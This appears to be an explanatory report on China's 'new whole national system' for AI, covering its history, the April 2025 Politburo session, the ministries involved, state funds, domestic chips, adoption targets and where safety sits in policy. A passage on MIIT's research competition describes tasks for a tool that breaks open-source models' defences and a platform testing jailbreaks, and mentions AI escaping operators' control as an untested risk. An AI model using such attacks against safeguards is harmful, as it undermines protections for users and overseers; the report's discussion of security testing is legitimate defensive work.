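# China's "new whole national system" for AI and what it means for safety oversight

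## What is the "new whole national system", and how did it come to cover AI?

The new whole national system (新型举国体制, *xinxing juguo tizhi*) is the Chinese Communist Party's method for concentrating ministries, companies, laboratories and money on technologies it ranks as strategic, within a market economy. It grew out of the campaigns that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, told the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, that China should use the system for artificial intelligence. In the same speech he asked for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Since then, the Chinese state has both promoted AI and tried to restrain it, partly through the same offices.

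The system has no settled English name. Xinhua, the state news agency, uses "new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide" in *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University uses "new structure for leveraging national capabilities" in its translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* uses "new nationwide system", and other writers prefer "new national system" or "new-style whole-of-nation system". All of these translate the same six Chinese characters. This report uses "new whole national system", the wording in Reuters' *Xi calls for AI self-reliance amid tariff war with United States* (2025).

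### From the bomb to the megaprojects

The older term, without the "new", is *juguo tizhi* (whole-of-nation system). Chinese speakers also use it for the way the state selects Olympic athletes. Naughton, Cheung and colleagues trace its use in technology in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (2023). They say the phrase clearly conveys that the individual is subordinate to the nation but leaves the mechanism vague.

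In practice, the mechanism was a committee with a powerful chairman. In 1962, after the split with the Soviet Union, the Party set up a Central Special Commission under Premier Zhou Enlai to push through the nuclear and missile programmes. Zhou led both the commission and the government, so he could coordinate 26 ministries and some 900 other entities and take scarce engineers and equipment from whichever bureau had them. Between 1964 and 1970 China tested an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb and a satellite, and the campaign is officially remembered as "Two Bombs, One Satellite".

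Beijing built similar directorates in response to shocks from abroad, after Western governments cut off technology in 1989 and after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Naughton and colleagues see the science commission of 2023, discussed below, as the fourth such directorate, and American sanctions as the shock that prompted it.

The old method worked for a handful of military goals, and it leaned heavily on absorbing and reverse-engineering foreign designs. It also had an easy time of it commercially: nobody had to sell an atomic bomb. The state was the only customer and price hardly mattered, whereas a chip or a language model has to find buyers and beat a rival's product. Here the "new" comes in. The Party still picks the goal and still supplies support, but companies do much of the research, compete with each other and sell at market prices. Naughton and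 colleagues list further changes of aim:

- The system now covers large fields of emerging technology as well as single weapons.
- It favours original invention over borrowing.
- It has to produce substitutes for imports that a foreign government could cut off.

Its typical unit is a consortium that carries a technology all the way from the laboratory problem to production, sales and military use.

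The adaptation began with 16 "megaprojects" in the state's science plan for 2006 to 2020. In 2011 the science ministry's megaproject office held a seminar in Shanghai on the new-style system. In 2012 a joint document from the Party's Central Committee and the government linked the term to the megaprojects and called for combining government support with market orientation. The phrase is therefore older than Xi's rule, though he is mostly responsible for its current importance.

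### The official texts of 2019, 2022 and 2023

The Central Committee wrote the term into a decision of 31 October 2019 on China's system of government. In the section on scientific innovation, the committee called for a new whole national system, under a socialist market economy, for tackling "key core technologies" (roughly, those on which whole industries depend and for which China often relies on foreigners). The English text in CSIS's bilingual *中共十九届四中全会《决定》* has only "a new system of key core technology research", which leaves out "whole national".

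On 6 September 2022 a Party commission on reform, chaired by Xi, adopted a guideline devoted to the system. Xinhua's English report, *Xi stresses improving system for achieving breakthroughs in core technologies in key* (2022), describes Xi calling for stronger Party and government leadership over major innovation, and for giving full play to the market, with enterprises in the dominant position. Xinhua's longer Chinese account, *习近平主持召开中央全面深化改革委员会第二十七次会议强调 健全关键核心技术攻关新型举国体制 全面加强资源节约工作* (2022), is more explicit about command. It includes an "authoritative" system of decision and command under the Party centre, alongside a better union of "effective market" and "capable government". Neither account explains how officials should choose when the market and the command system conflict.

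In March 2023, the leadership created the system's command body, the Central Science and Technology Commission. According to CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), a translation of the founding text, the commission deliberates on major science strategy, decides the country's strategic research tasks, arranges the work of the national laboratories and coordinates civilian with military research. Its predecessors were coordinating groups under the government, but the commission is a Party body and, as Naughton and colleagues point out, can make policy and issue documents in its own name. *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (Qian, 2023) places it directly below the Politburo and above the science ministry.

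Observers disagree about whether this weakened the ministry. CSET's translators say it did. The University of Marburg's *The Technocracy* (2025) describes the ministry as giving up project management to concentrate on strategy, with the whole ministry becoming the commission's executive office, so it seems to have exchanged one role for another rather than simply lost power. A smaller clause in the plan matters for oversight because it changed the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, the country's senior panel on research ethics, from a decision-making body of the government to an expert committee under the new commission. The panel therefore answers to the body responsible for mobilising research.

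### The study session of 25 April 2025

The passages on the system in these texts don't single out any technology. Xi linked the system to AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025. At these sessions, held roughly every six weeks, an expert lectures on one subject, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech. Xinhua then publishes a summary, called the readout. The lecturer at the April session was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition.

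A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released open-weight models that came close to the American frontier, despite more than two years of American controls on the chips that supply compute. An anonymous essay in ChinaTalk calls DeepSeek the obvious reason for the session, because if officials began preparing in January, a few months of work would have taken them to April. This explanation is a reasonable guess based on the timing.

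Xi began his remarks with the new whole national system. He said that with AI changing fast, China had to make full use of the system, rely on itself and give priority to practical application. He praised a leap in the country's overall AI strength but admitted that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and key core technologies. It had to face the gap, he said, and redouble its efforts. The admission appears in Chinese in China Youth Daily (2025) and in English in Xinhua's report. CSET's translation lacks this passage, the plainest statement of what was wrong, and goes straight from the praise to the call to face "disparities".

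To address these weaknesses, Xi wanted concentrated work on high-end chips and basic software, and an AI base of hardware and software that is "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), meaning China can build and run it without foreign suppliers. Companies were to lead an innovation network that also included universities, research institutes and users. The state would help with computing infrastructure, data, tax policy, procurement and finance.

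The next paragraph is entirely about risk. Xi said AI brings "risks and challenges not seen before". He asked officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines, and to set up systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控; the first word also means "secure"). He closed with international cooperation and help for developing countries.

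Much of this had already appeared in the Politburo's only earlier session on AI, on 31 October 2018. The full readout, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), shows that Xi already wanted stronger basic theory and core technology in Chinese hands, counted on China's data and large market, and asked for AI to be "secure, reliable, and controllable". The readout did not mention the new whole national system or warning or emergency systems, and it covered risk in a few sentences within a long passage on welfare and public services.

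Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, compared the two readouts in DigiChina's *Forum*. They reckoned that the leadership had never before called AI's risks unprecedented, and that documents at this level usually give safety a sentence or two. Helen Toner of CSET, in the same collection, was struck more by the continuity. The 2025 readout does not mention generative AI, large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), although nearly all developments in the field since 2018 concerned them.

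### What a readout can show

A readout is good evidence of what Xi wants officials to hear. According to the ChinaTalk essay, Party staff choose the expert and shape the lecture with him, and there can be three dress rehearsals. One lecturer from 2013 recalled preparing for more than three months. The leader has usually settled on a view before the session begins, and the session serves to broadcast it.

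Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reports that provincial leaders quickly declared their agreement with Xi's line in public. On 3 June 2025 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, held a leadership meeting to turn Xi's "important instructions" into work plans. *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'* (Johnson, 2025) treats this meeting as the start of a new phase. Xi again stressed a whole-of-nation approach at his first formal meeting with ministers in 2026, while warning provinces against reckless spending, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026).

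A readout is poor evidence of what the Politburo debated, and it has no legal force. This one contains no budget, deadline or company name. Its risk paragraph is especially hard to interpret because Xi described no scenario. He may have meant unwelcome political content, fraud, or systems that escape human control. Wagner and Zhou find it plausible but unconfirmed that the most advanced risks were on the agenda.

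Analysts therefore disagreed about what the paragraph would lead to. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, took its concrete wording as a sign that regulation was imminent. Wagner and Zhou were unsure that the paragraph would speed anything up, since the standards bodies already had detailed workplans. The ChinaTalk writer noted that the Central Committee had already called for a system of AI safety supervision in July 2024, and that little of substance had come of it nine months later.

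Analysts also disagree over how much command the system involves. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who also contributed to DigiChina's collection, reads Xi's speech as a commitment to balance, in which government organises and supplies resources but relies on the market for breakthroughs. She notes that after ChatGPT appeared, Beijing worked to widen access to compute and data rather than putting its main resources behind a few chosen AGI champions. Johnson sees a mobilisation in which firms must align with Party-defined missions to get state support, and nominally private companies such as DeepSeek will take on quasi-public duties like sharing data. The speech fits both readings, because Xi asked for enterprises to lead and for the nation to concentrate its strength, so only the record of money, contracts and ownership can settle the disagreement.

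### Who does what

The Party leadership sets the direction of AI policy in China, and many state bodies divide up the work, with considerable overlap and no single ministry in charge.

| Body | Its part in AI |
|---|---|
| Politburo | Sets the Party line that every other body has to follow |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Decides national research priorities for the Party leadership |
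| State Council | China's cabinet; turns the Party line into national programmes and regulations |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | The planning commission; coordinates investment, infrastructure and the spread of AI through the economy |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes the AI and chip industries, brings AI into factories and sets industrial standards |
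| Ministry of Science and Technology | Plans research strategy and staffs the science commission |
| Ministry of Commerce | Administers export controls, including licences for sending technology abroad |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content and runs the filing, the registration and security assessment that public generative AI services need before launch |
| TC260 | The national standards committee for cybersecurity; writes most of China's technical AI safety standards |
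| Ministry of State Security | The civilian intelligence service; treats AI as a matter of national security |

The AI Plus programme, which aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life, is an example of the chain. The State Council issued the governing opinions in 2025, and the NDRC's high-technology department then published an article supporting them. *Reflections on 石英, 智能社会”研究三题* (2025) discusses both texts.

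The CAC and TC260 are the closest China has to what other countries would call an AI safety regulator, but the CAC works on online content and services, TC260 works on cybersecurity, and neither works only on AI safety. The Diplomat's *The Party Rules* (2023) predicted that the science commission would follow the CAC's example and use administrative action and legislation to gain direct control over critical technologies.

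The overlap is clearest at MIIT, where officials have to promote AI products and also look for reasons to hold them back. At the June 2025 meeting, its leaders set out a plan to speed up the use of large models in manufacturing and to build in safeguards such as detection of AI-generated media, ethics frameworks and oversight of technological risk.

In September 2026, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin called for China to swiftly establish a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports. Xi had asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response seventeen months earlier. Chen may have had something broader in mind, but his wording suggests that the security service still considered whatever officials had built by then well short of complete.

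## How does the state steer AI development?

The state steers AI development mostly by funding companies, finding them customers and setting numerical targets, and only occasionally by giving direct orders. The Party leadership names a goal, ministries break it into tasks, provinces and cities add their own money, and companies apply to take part. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) translates the official slogan for this as "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The firmest orders so far concern infrastructure, above all which chips a data centre may buy.

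### From a speech to a provincial plan

At the April 2025 study session Xi asked for AI that is useful in practice. That request is fairly easy to follow downwards, because Chinese officials like to cite the instruction they are carrying out. It went first to the industry ministry, MIIT, whose leaders met on 3 June, 39 days after the speech. According to the overseas edition of People's Daily (2025), the Party's newspaper, they settled on four lines of work:

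- strengthen the base, meaning more computing power, a planned mix of general models and models for single industries, software that fits the available hardware, and good industrial datasets;
- put large models to work in the main branches of manufacturing, and bring on service companies that can install them;
- write technical standards, sorted by type and level;
- build up the surrounding industry, from leading firms and small specialists to open-source communities.

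The newspaper's account of the meeting gives no budget or deadline for any of the four. Local officials supplied targets and dates. On 11 August 2025, three Shanghai agencies issued a plan for AI in manufacturing, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市加快推动“AI+制造”发展的实施方案* (2025). The plan, described as the local execution of national strategy, aims within three years to bring AI into 3,000 manufacturing firms and produce ten benchmark models for particular industries. The adjacent province of Jiangsu did not issue its plan until June 2026. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for "Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing"* (2026) promises that by 2027 every industrial enterprise above a set size will have been assessed for where it could use AI, and it also promises around 100 industrial agents (AI programs that carry out tasks in several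 steps).

Eight national bodies signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). One of them is the commission that supervises the central government's own companies, so it can directly instruct some of the plan's intended users. The CAC, which vets public AI services before launch, also signed this plan to spread AI faster.

The chain is less orderly than these dates imply. The People's Daily article, published six days after the June meeting, listed provincial measures from earlier in the year. Guangdong was offering up to 50 million yuan to a national-level innovation centre for AI and robotics, and up to 10 million to a provincial one. Zhejiang aimed to have three companies of 100-billion-yuan scale by 2027. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes similar local efforts after the national AI plan of 2017,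 when provinces and cities launched their own strategies, built research parks and competed with subsidies to become AI hubs. A Politburo instruction probably helps local officials justify spending that many of them already wanted.

### Open competitions for research tasks

Companies usually deal with this system as applicants. One of MIIT's main tools is the open competition, 揭榜挂帅 (*jiebang guashuai*), roughly "take down the notice and take command". Officials publish a problem and a target, teams volunteer to solve it, and a test determines who has succeeded. The round for AI in industry began on 5 November 2025 with MIIT's notice *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), which cites Xi's instructions on AI in its first sentence.

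Each team has one lead organisation and at most four partners, which can be firms, universities or research institutes. Teams had 15 days to register. Each provincial industry department then recommends up to 50 projects, and each central state-owned group up to five. Beijing, Shanghai, Shandong, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan got 20 extra places each because they had offered support measures. MIIT draws up a shortlist, and the teams on it have up to two years to deliver. An outside testing body measures the results before MIIT names the winners.

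MIIT promises no central grant in the notice. It asks the provinces to find funding, test sites and first customers for shortlisted teams, and tells them to let companies choose whether to enter. The ministry therefore decides what counts as success while spending very little, and the provinces, which compete for places, pay for much of the work.

An accompanying guide, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, lists the tasks. Its 54 entries range from steelmaking models and humanoid robots to a large-format Braille display, and the last is a catch-all for other ideas. Nearly all have a numerical target to meet by 2027. For example, a reasoning model must reach expert level in mathematical proof and scientific problems and rank among the world's best on specialist tests.

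Four of the entries deal with security. One requires a tool that can break through the defences of open-source models in at least 80 per cent of attempts and then harden them. After hardening, unfamiliar attacks should succeed at least 80 per cent less often, and performance should fall by no more than 3 per cent. Another requires a testing platform that covers at least ten kinds of attack, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The other two concern data protection and the use of AI to diagnose weaknesses in computer networks. These tools are useful, and the competition format suits them because they can be judged against numerical targets. But no entry requires a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon or could escape its operators' control. In this competition, MIIT treats safety mainly as protecting the model and its data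 from attackers.

### Guidance funds and the two national funds

The state prefers to buy shares when larger sums are involved. A government guidance fund (政府引导基金) combines public money with money raised by professional managers, who choose the companies to invest in. Singer and Sheehan date the first of these funds to 2005 and count an average of 238 new government venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018. These funds reached inland regions where private venture capital was absent.

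In January 2026, for example, three of Shanghai's "funds of funds", which invest in other funds, chose 17 sub-funds from 53 applicants. According to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026), they plan to invest 4.71 billion yuan in the sub-funds, which will have a combined size of 22.89 billion. That is about a fifth of the total, and the sub-funds' managers must raise the rest from other investors, who may also be state bodies. Only six of the sub-funds are for AI, while seven are for biomedicine and four for chips, so counting the full 22.89 billion as AI funding would be a large overestimate.

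Almost all the money in the national AI fund comes from the national chip fund, so adding their totals would count the same money twice. The third phase of the chip fund, often called the Big Fund, dates from May 2024 and has 344 billion yuan of registered capital, according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025). The AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion. Zhang (2025) reports that the chip fund put in 60 billion yuan of that and is the AI fund's only limited partner, meaning the investor that supplies money and leaves the management to others.

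The AI fund also has 13 years to invest its money, which officials call "patient capital". Spread evenly, that is about 4.6 billion yuan a year, while the AI industry's output in 2025 was 1.2 trillion yuan, according to CGTN's *MIIT minister* (2026). The Information reported that DeepSeek's first funding round, which closed in June 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan, including any state money.

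City money can matter more to a single developer. Zhipu, one of China's larger model start-ups, raised over a billion yuan in March 2025 from investors that included two state-owned groups in Hangzhou. Caixin Global (2025) also lists backers in Zhuhai and Chengdu that month and Beijing's AI industry fund in April. Shanghai state firms added about $140 million in July. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms* puts the state capital that Zhipu raised between March and July at more than 3 billion yuan. Several cities wanted a stake in Zhipu shortly before it went public, which could have happened without any single office in Beijing planning it.

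### Compute, and the 2 trillion yuan

The state has worked on computing power longer than on any other part of the groundwork for AI. Since 2022 the "East Data, West Computing" project has moved data centres towards western and northern provinces such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheap. Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, place this infrastructure, together with domestic chips, at the base of the whole Chinese AI industry. A vice-minister of industry told reporters in April that the country had 1,882 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity by the end of March 2026 (China Electronics News, 2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second, measured here in the 16-bit "half-precision" arithmetic common in AI training. The figure covers installed capacity and doesn't show how much of it is used.

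Much of that capacity sits in separate centres with different owners and incompatible hardware. In May 2025 MIIT sent provincial departments and the state telecoms carriers a plan for linking them. The plan gives each public computing resource a standard identifier so that customers can find and rent spare capacity anywhere in the country. The ministry's explanation in China Electronics News compares the intended result to water and electricity supply.

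Compute vouchers are local subsidies that cover part of a company's bill for rented computing power. They cost the state less than building a data centre for each firm, and they let the firm decide what to train. Beijing offers a larger version to companies that build leading models for a whole industry, reimbursing up to 30 million yuan of computing costs if the model meets a high enough standard. In spring 2026 MIIT added a national programme of affordable compute for small and medium-sized firms.

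The largest and least settled figure in Chinese AI policy is a proposed investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years in linked data centres. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported on 9 June 2026 that the planning commission and other agencies were drafting the plan, under which state carriers such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres. Avcioglu (2026), in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*, adds from the same report that government bonds and state funds would provide most of the money, domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology, and the centres would form one network by 2028. With the power grid included, the total could reach 5 trillion yuan. Avcioglu also notes that the talks were at an early stage and that neither the commission nor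 the finance ministry had announced anything.

The consultancy Trivium China points out in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that officials had used the same figure in January 2025, when they launched guidelines on data infrastructure and projected that the work would "drive" about 2 trillion yuan of total investment over five years. If both figures describe the same investment, little of the plan is new, but they may differ. The 2025 figure was a projection of all the investment the policy would prompt, while Bloomberg's figure is for a plan with named funding sources and excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

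In July, The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all* reported that Beijing had "earmarked" the money. It relied on the same Bloomberg report from June, so "earmarked" doesn't reflect a new decision. Even if the money has been earmarked, the plan comes to about $60 billion a year, while the same article puts leading American companies' AI spending at $725 billion in 2026. Lower data centre construction costs in China narrow the gap somewhat but come nowhere near closing it.

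### Laboratories, data and standards

State laboratories take on research that has no buyer yet, and cities add their own laboratories to the national ones. The Beijing government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) counts 21 national key laboratories in the capital's AI sector, along with a first batch of 23 municipal AI laboratories and four newer research institutions.

Data is harder for the state to command, since a steelmaker has little reason to show its production records to a competitor. To get round this, the competition guide includes tasks that commit firms to sharing data when they enter. One calls for industrial datasets with at least a trillion tokens of text (the word fragments that a language model processes), used to train and test at least five models. Another calls for a common platform on which three or more organisations connect their data and train models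 together.

The state also steers AI development less visibly, through standards. A data centre that wants to sell capacity through the national network will need to adopt the common identifiers and interfaces, and a supplier whose equipment can't support them will lose business even if no official bans it. MIIT's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, told People's Daily that the ministry would use its AI standardisation committee to speed up work on the standards industry most urgently needs.

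### Announced, committed and spent

These sums differ a great deal in how firm they are.

| Sum in yuan | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 trillion over five years | Linked data centres | Reported draft, without official confirmation (Avcioglu) |
| 344 billion | Third phase of the national chip fund | Committed as registered capital (The Star) |
| 60.06 billion over 13 years | National AI fund | Committed; 60 billion of it comes out of the chip fund (Zhang) |
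| 22.89 billion | 17 Shanghai sub-funds for chips, biomedicine and AI | Planned size, with 4.71 billion from the city's funds of funds (Shanghai government) |
| More than 3 billion | State investors' money for Zhipu, March to July 2025 | Raised by the company (TMTPost) |
| Up to 30 million per model | Beijing's compute subsidy | A ceiling, payable only if the model qualifies (People's Daily) |

Only the Zhipu row shows money reaching an AI developer, and it doesn't show what Zhipu has spent the money on. Zhang says the chip fund has "injected" the full 60 billion into the AI fund, which is a transfer between two state funds. AI companies receive the money when the AI fund buys their shares.

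### Domestic AI chips, from fund to developer

American controls limit which chips Nvidia can sell to China, and Chinese substitutes are weaker. The state uses nearly all of these instruments to address this problem. The financing came first, with the 344 billion yuan of May 2024. The research target came on 5 November 2025, as the first entry in MIIT's competition guide. The target is a chip for training large models that by 2027 reaches at least 90 per cent of the half-precision performance of advanced foreign training chips. The guide doesn't name a foreign chip for comparison, so how hard the target is to meet will depend largely on which chip the testers choose and what year it is from.

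Software is also an obstacle. Developers have written much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and it must be converted before it will run on anything else. The guide therefore includes a second entry, for a tool that can move a model to at least five kinds of chip with no more than 1 per cent loss of accuracy. A third entry is for an operating system that can train one model across as many as 100,000 chips of different makes, which would let developers partly compensate for lower-quality chips by using more of them.

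On the day MIIT issued its notice, Reuters reported that regulators had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) carries the story, which relies on two unnamed sources. Centres less than 30 per cent complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel their orders. Unlike a research competition, the rule gives Chinese chipmakers customers whether or not their chips are better.

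In December MIIT added processors from Huawei and Cambricon to its list of approved suppliers, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Agarwal's *China turns to domestic AI chips, looks to cut dependence*. Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers* explains that the list goes to ministries, state-owned companies and public institutions and is meant to encourage them to buy Chinese hardware. In May 2026 the state's technology security bodies certified nine domestic AI chips for government purchase, in a new category. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* names two each from Huawei and Alibaba and one each from five other firms, but none from Cambricon, despite its place on the December list.

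Alibaba connects this chain to a model developer. Its chip division, T-Head, designed the two certified Zhenwu processors, and another part of the group develops the Qwen models. Certification opens the state market to Alibaba's chips, but it isn't evidence that Alibaba trains Qwen on them. Yu judged in September 2026 that imported chips still dominate the upper end of the market. Nvidia's H200 chips had also begun to return to China in small numbers by July, according to The Business Times.

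The state puts pressure on developers without a chip business, such as Zhipu or DeepSeek, through the data centres they use. To train or run a model in a new data centre that has any state funding, a developer has to make the model work on Chinese chips. This requirement becomes harder to avoid as the state funds more centres, and the reported 80 per cent rule would extend it across a national network. Yu calls the outcome a guaranteed minimum demand for domestic chips. However, Tom's Hardware warns in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that Chinese chip production could be too limited to meet the 2028 date.

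### What a company gains and what it owes

A company that follows the state's direction gets investors who can wait for returns, cheaper computing, industrial data and customers whom officials have told or encouraged to buy Chinese products. It may also gain political standing. When the Private Economy Promotion Law came out in April 2025, state media cited DeepSeek as a "key player" that could expect strategic financing, as Johnson noted in his brief for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group.

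The documents set out some of what the company must do in return. In a research competition, it must deliver within two years and submit to an outside test. If it takes on one of the data tasks, it must share. If it builds a data centre with state money, it cannot use foreign chips, according to Reuters. These duties are tied to a particular project or subsidy, so a firm can avoid them by not applying.

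Johnson argues that the obligations go much further. He writes that under a 2025 government plan on intellectual property, firms in major state projects must contribute their own IP to national pools and accept centralised arbitration of disputes. He also treats the Private Economy Promotion Law as a source of "quasi-public obligations". If the first claim is right, a developer that joined a state project could lose exclusive use of the methods that set it apart. But Johnson quotes no clause from either text, and both claims remain unverified. He describes the IP plan as a policy document, not a statute. His evidence on the law is mostly about how state media presented it, which shows more about the favours on offer than about legal duties. This is weak support for his conclusion of "unambiguous state integration".

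Still, companies consider these offers under political pressure. Singer and Sheehan describe how the Party cracked down on large technology firms between 2020 and 2022. Regulators stopped Ant Group's stock-market listing, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi, and in some cases state entities acquired board seats. None of this required a firm to break a research contract. An executive who remembers it may well enter a voluntary competition more to avoid similar treatment than to win the prize.

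## What does the state want from AI?

China's leaders want AI that runs on Chinese chips and software, spreads through the whole economy and speeds up scientific research. They also want it to be safe, and describe safety as a condition on the other three goals. The State Council has set percentage targets and deadlines for the spread of AI, but none for safety in the same documents.

The order of the goals depends on the document. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, the state's programme for 2026 to 2030, chips come before applications. The AI Plus opinions of August 2025 begin with science and reach chips only in item 9 of 14.

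### Chips and basic software

In April 2025 Xi asked for an AI base that China could build and run without foreign suppliers. Planners took this up in chapter 8 of the Five-Year Plan, which begins with a call to improve the new whole national system. They want "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) and decisive breakthroughs in several fields, including integrated circuits and basic software. AI is also first on the plan's list of frontier research, and the first task listed under it is to develop high-performance AI chips and dependable software to run on them.

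In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, the collection of expert comments on the April session, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society explains the urgency by suggesting that the leadership probably sees falling behind in AI as an existential threat. He expected a forthcoming American export framework to give Washington a veto over where anyone could develop advanced AI.

These passages are strongly worded but set no performance or output figure for AI chips. MIIT's research competition does set a performance target, which makes it much firmer.

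Planners also expect the goals to help each other, so adoption is partly a means to self-reliance. One of their phrases for this is 以用促攻, roughly "use it in order to crack it". When factories and data centres run a domestic chip, its maker gets revenue and complaints, which help it improve the next version.

### Use across the economy

The State Council, China's cabinet, set the adoption targets in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, published on 26 August 2025. It wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered the stage of an "intelligent economy and smart society". The programme covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's welfare, governance and international cooperation.

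The target percentages are loosely defined. The State Council doesn't say what they are percentages of, which could be people, households or firms, and doesn't name anyone to measure them. The Chinese original also has 等 ("and the like") after devices and agents, which CSET's English translation drops, so the category is wider than it appears in English. The State Council's examples of smart devices include AI phones, connected cars and wearables, so people replacing their old phones could deliver a fair part of the target without any factory or hospital changing how it works.

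Local officials copy the numbers anyway. In July 2026 the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeated the 90 per cent target and added one of its own, a core intelligent-economy industry worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030. For safety, the city wants its governance system and regulatory framework to be "basically sound" (基本健全) by the same year, but it sets no measurable target.

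None of the Five-Year Plan's 20 main indicators measures AI directly. The closest is core digital industries' share of national output, which planners want to raise from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent by 2030. They class this target as "expected" (预期性), a weaker status than "binding" (约束性).

The emphasis on use has grown since. The government's 2026 work report set the goal of a "smart economy" for the first time. Industry insiders and foreign investors took this to mean that AI is moving out of the laboratory, according to a China Daily article republished by the World Internet Conference (2026). On 16 October 2026, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that included a progress report on AI Plus. According to Xinhua's readout, ministers were to let practical application drive technological innovation (以落地应用牵引技术创新).

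Five days later the general offices of the Party and the cabinet again called for full implementation of AI Plus. They also said companies should, as a rule, lead state research projects that have a clear industrial purpose, the Hong Kong outlet etnet (2026) reported.

### Faster science

Science is the first of the six AI Plus fields. The State Council wants large models built for scientific work, open datasets to train them on and faster progress "from zero to one", meaning original discoveries. It also wants researchers to combine AI with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and the next generation of mobile networks, and philosophers and social scientists to study how AI affects human judgement and ethical norms.

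On 9 October 2026, the Party and the cabinet issued joint guidelines on developing "new quality productive forces", *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026). The phrase is Xi's term for growth that comes from advanced technology and higher productivity. An NDRC official said the guidelines turn Xi's statements on the idea since July 2023 into 19 tasks, according to the National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026).

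Under the guidelines, AI is supposed to lead a change in how scientists work and make research more efficient. This goal comes at the end of an item about turning research into products, and the NDRC official cited Xi's view that innovation is not finished with a published paper or a patent. The leadership wants discoveries, but it seems to value them mainly for the industries that might follow.

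### Safety as a condition

Officials usually join growth and safety with the verb 统筹, which means to plan or coordinate two things together. The AI Plus opinions follow this pattern. They include "security and controllability" among five requirements at the start, then cover safety in more detail in item 14, the last before the arrangements for carrying out the programme. In that item, the State Council lists the risks of opaque models, hallucinations (false output presented as fact) and algorithmic bias, and repeats Xi's request for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

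| Document | What growth gets | Where AI safety stands | What safety gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | Adoption above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030; NDRC coordinates the programme | Opening requirements; item 14 of 14 | No number, date or body of its own |
| Five-Year Plan, 2026 to 2030 | Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP by 2030 | Last task in the entry on AI research, alongside the plan's wider provisions on national security | No place among the 20 main indicators |
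| Guidelines, 9 October 2026 | No figure for AI; the Party's financial and economic office and the NDRC track progress | Last sentence of item 10, on AI Plus; a clause in item 15 | No number, date or body of its own |
| State Council meeting, 16 October 2026 | No figure or date | Last sentence on AI | No number, date or named body |

The contrast between growth and safety is sharpest in the AI Plus opinions. By October 2026 there were no new figures for either, but the NDRC was still responsible for pursuing growth.

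This is reasonably defensible, because papers at this level set a direction and leave ministries to write the rules. China already has a filing system backed by a regulator, and in item 13 of the opinions, the State Council asks officials to improve that system. Safety is also harder to measure than the number of phones.

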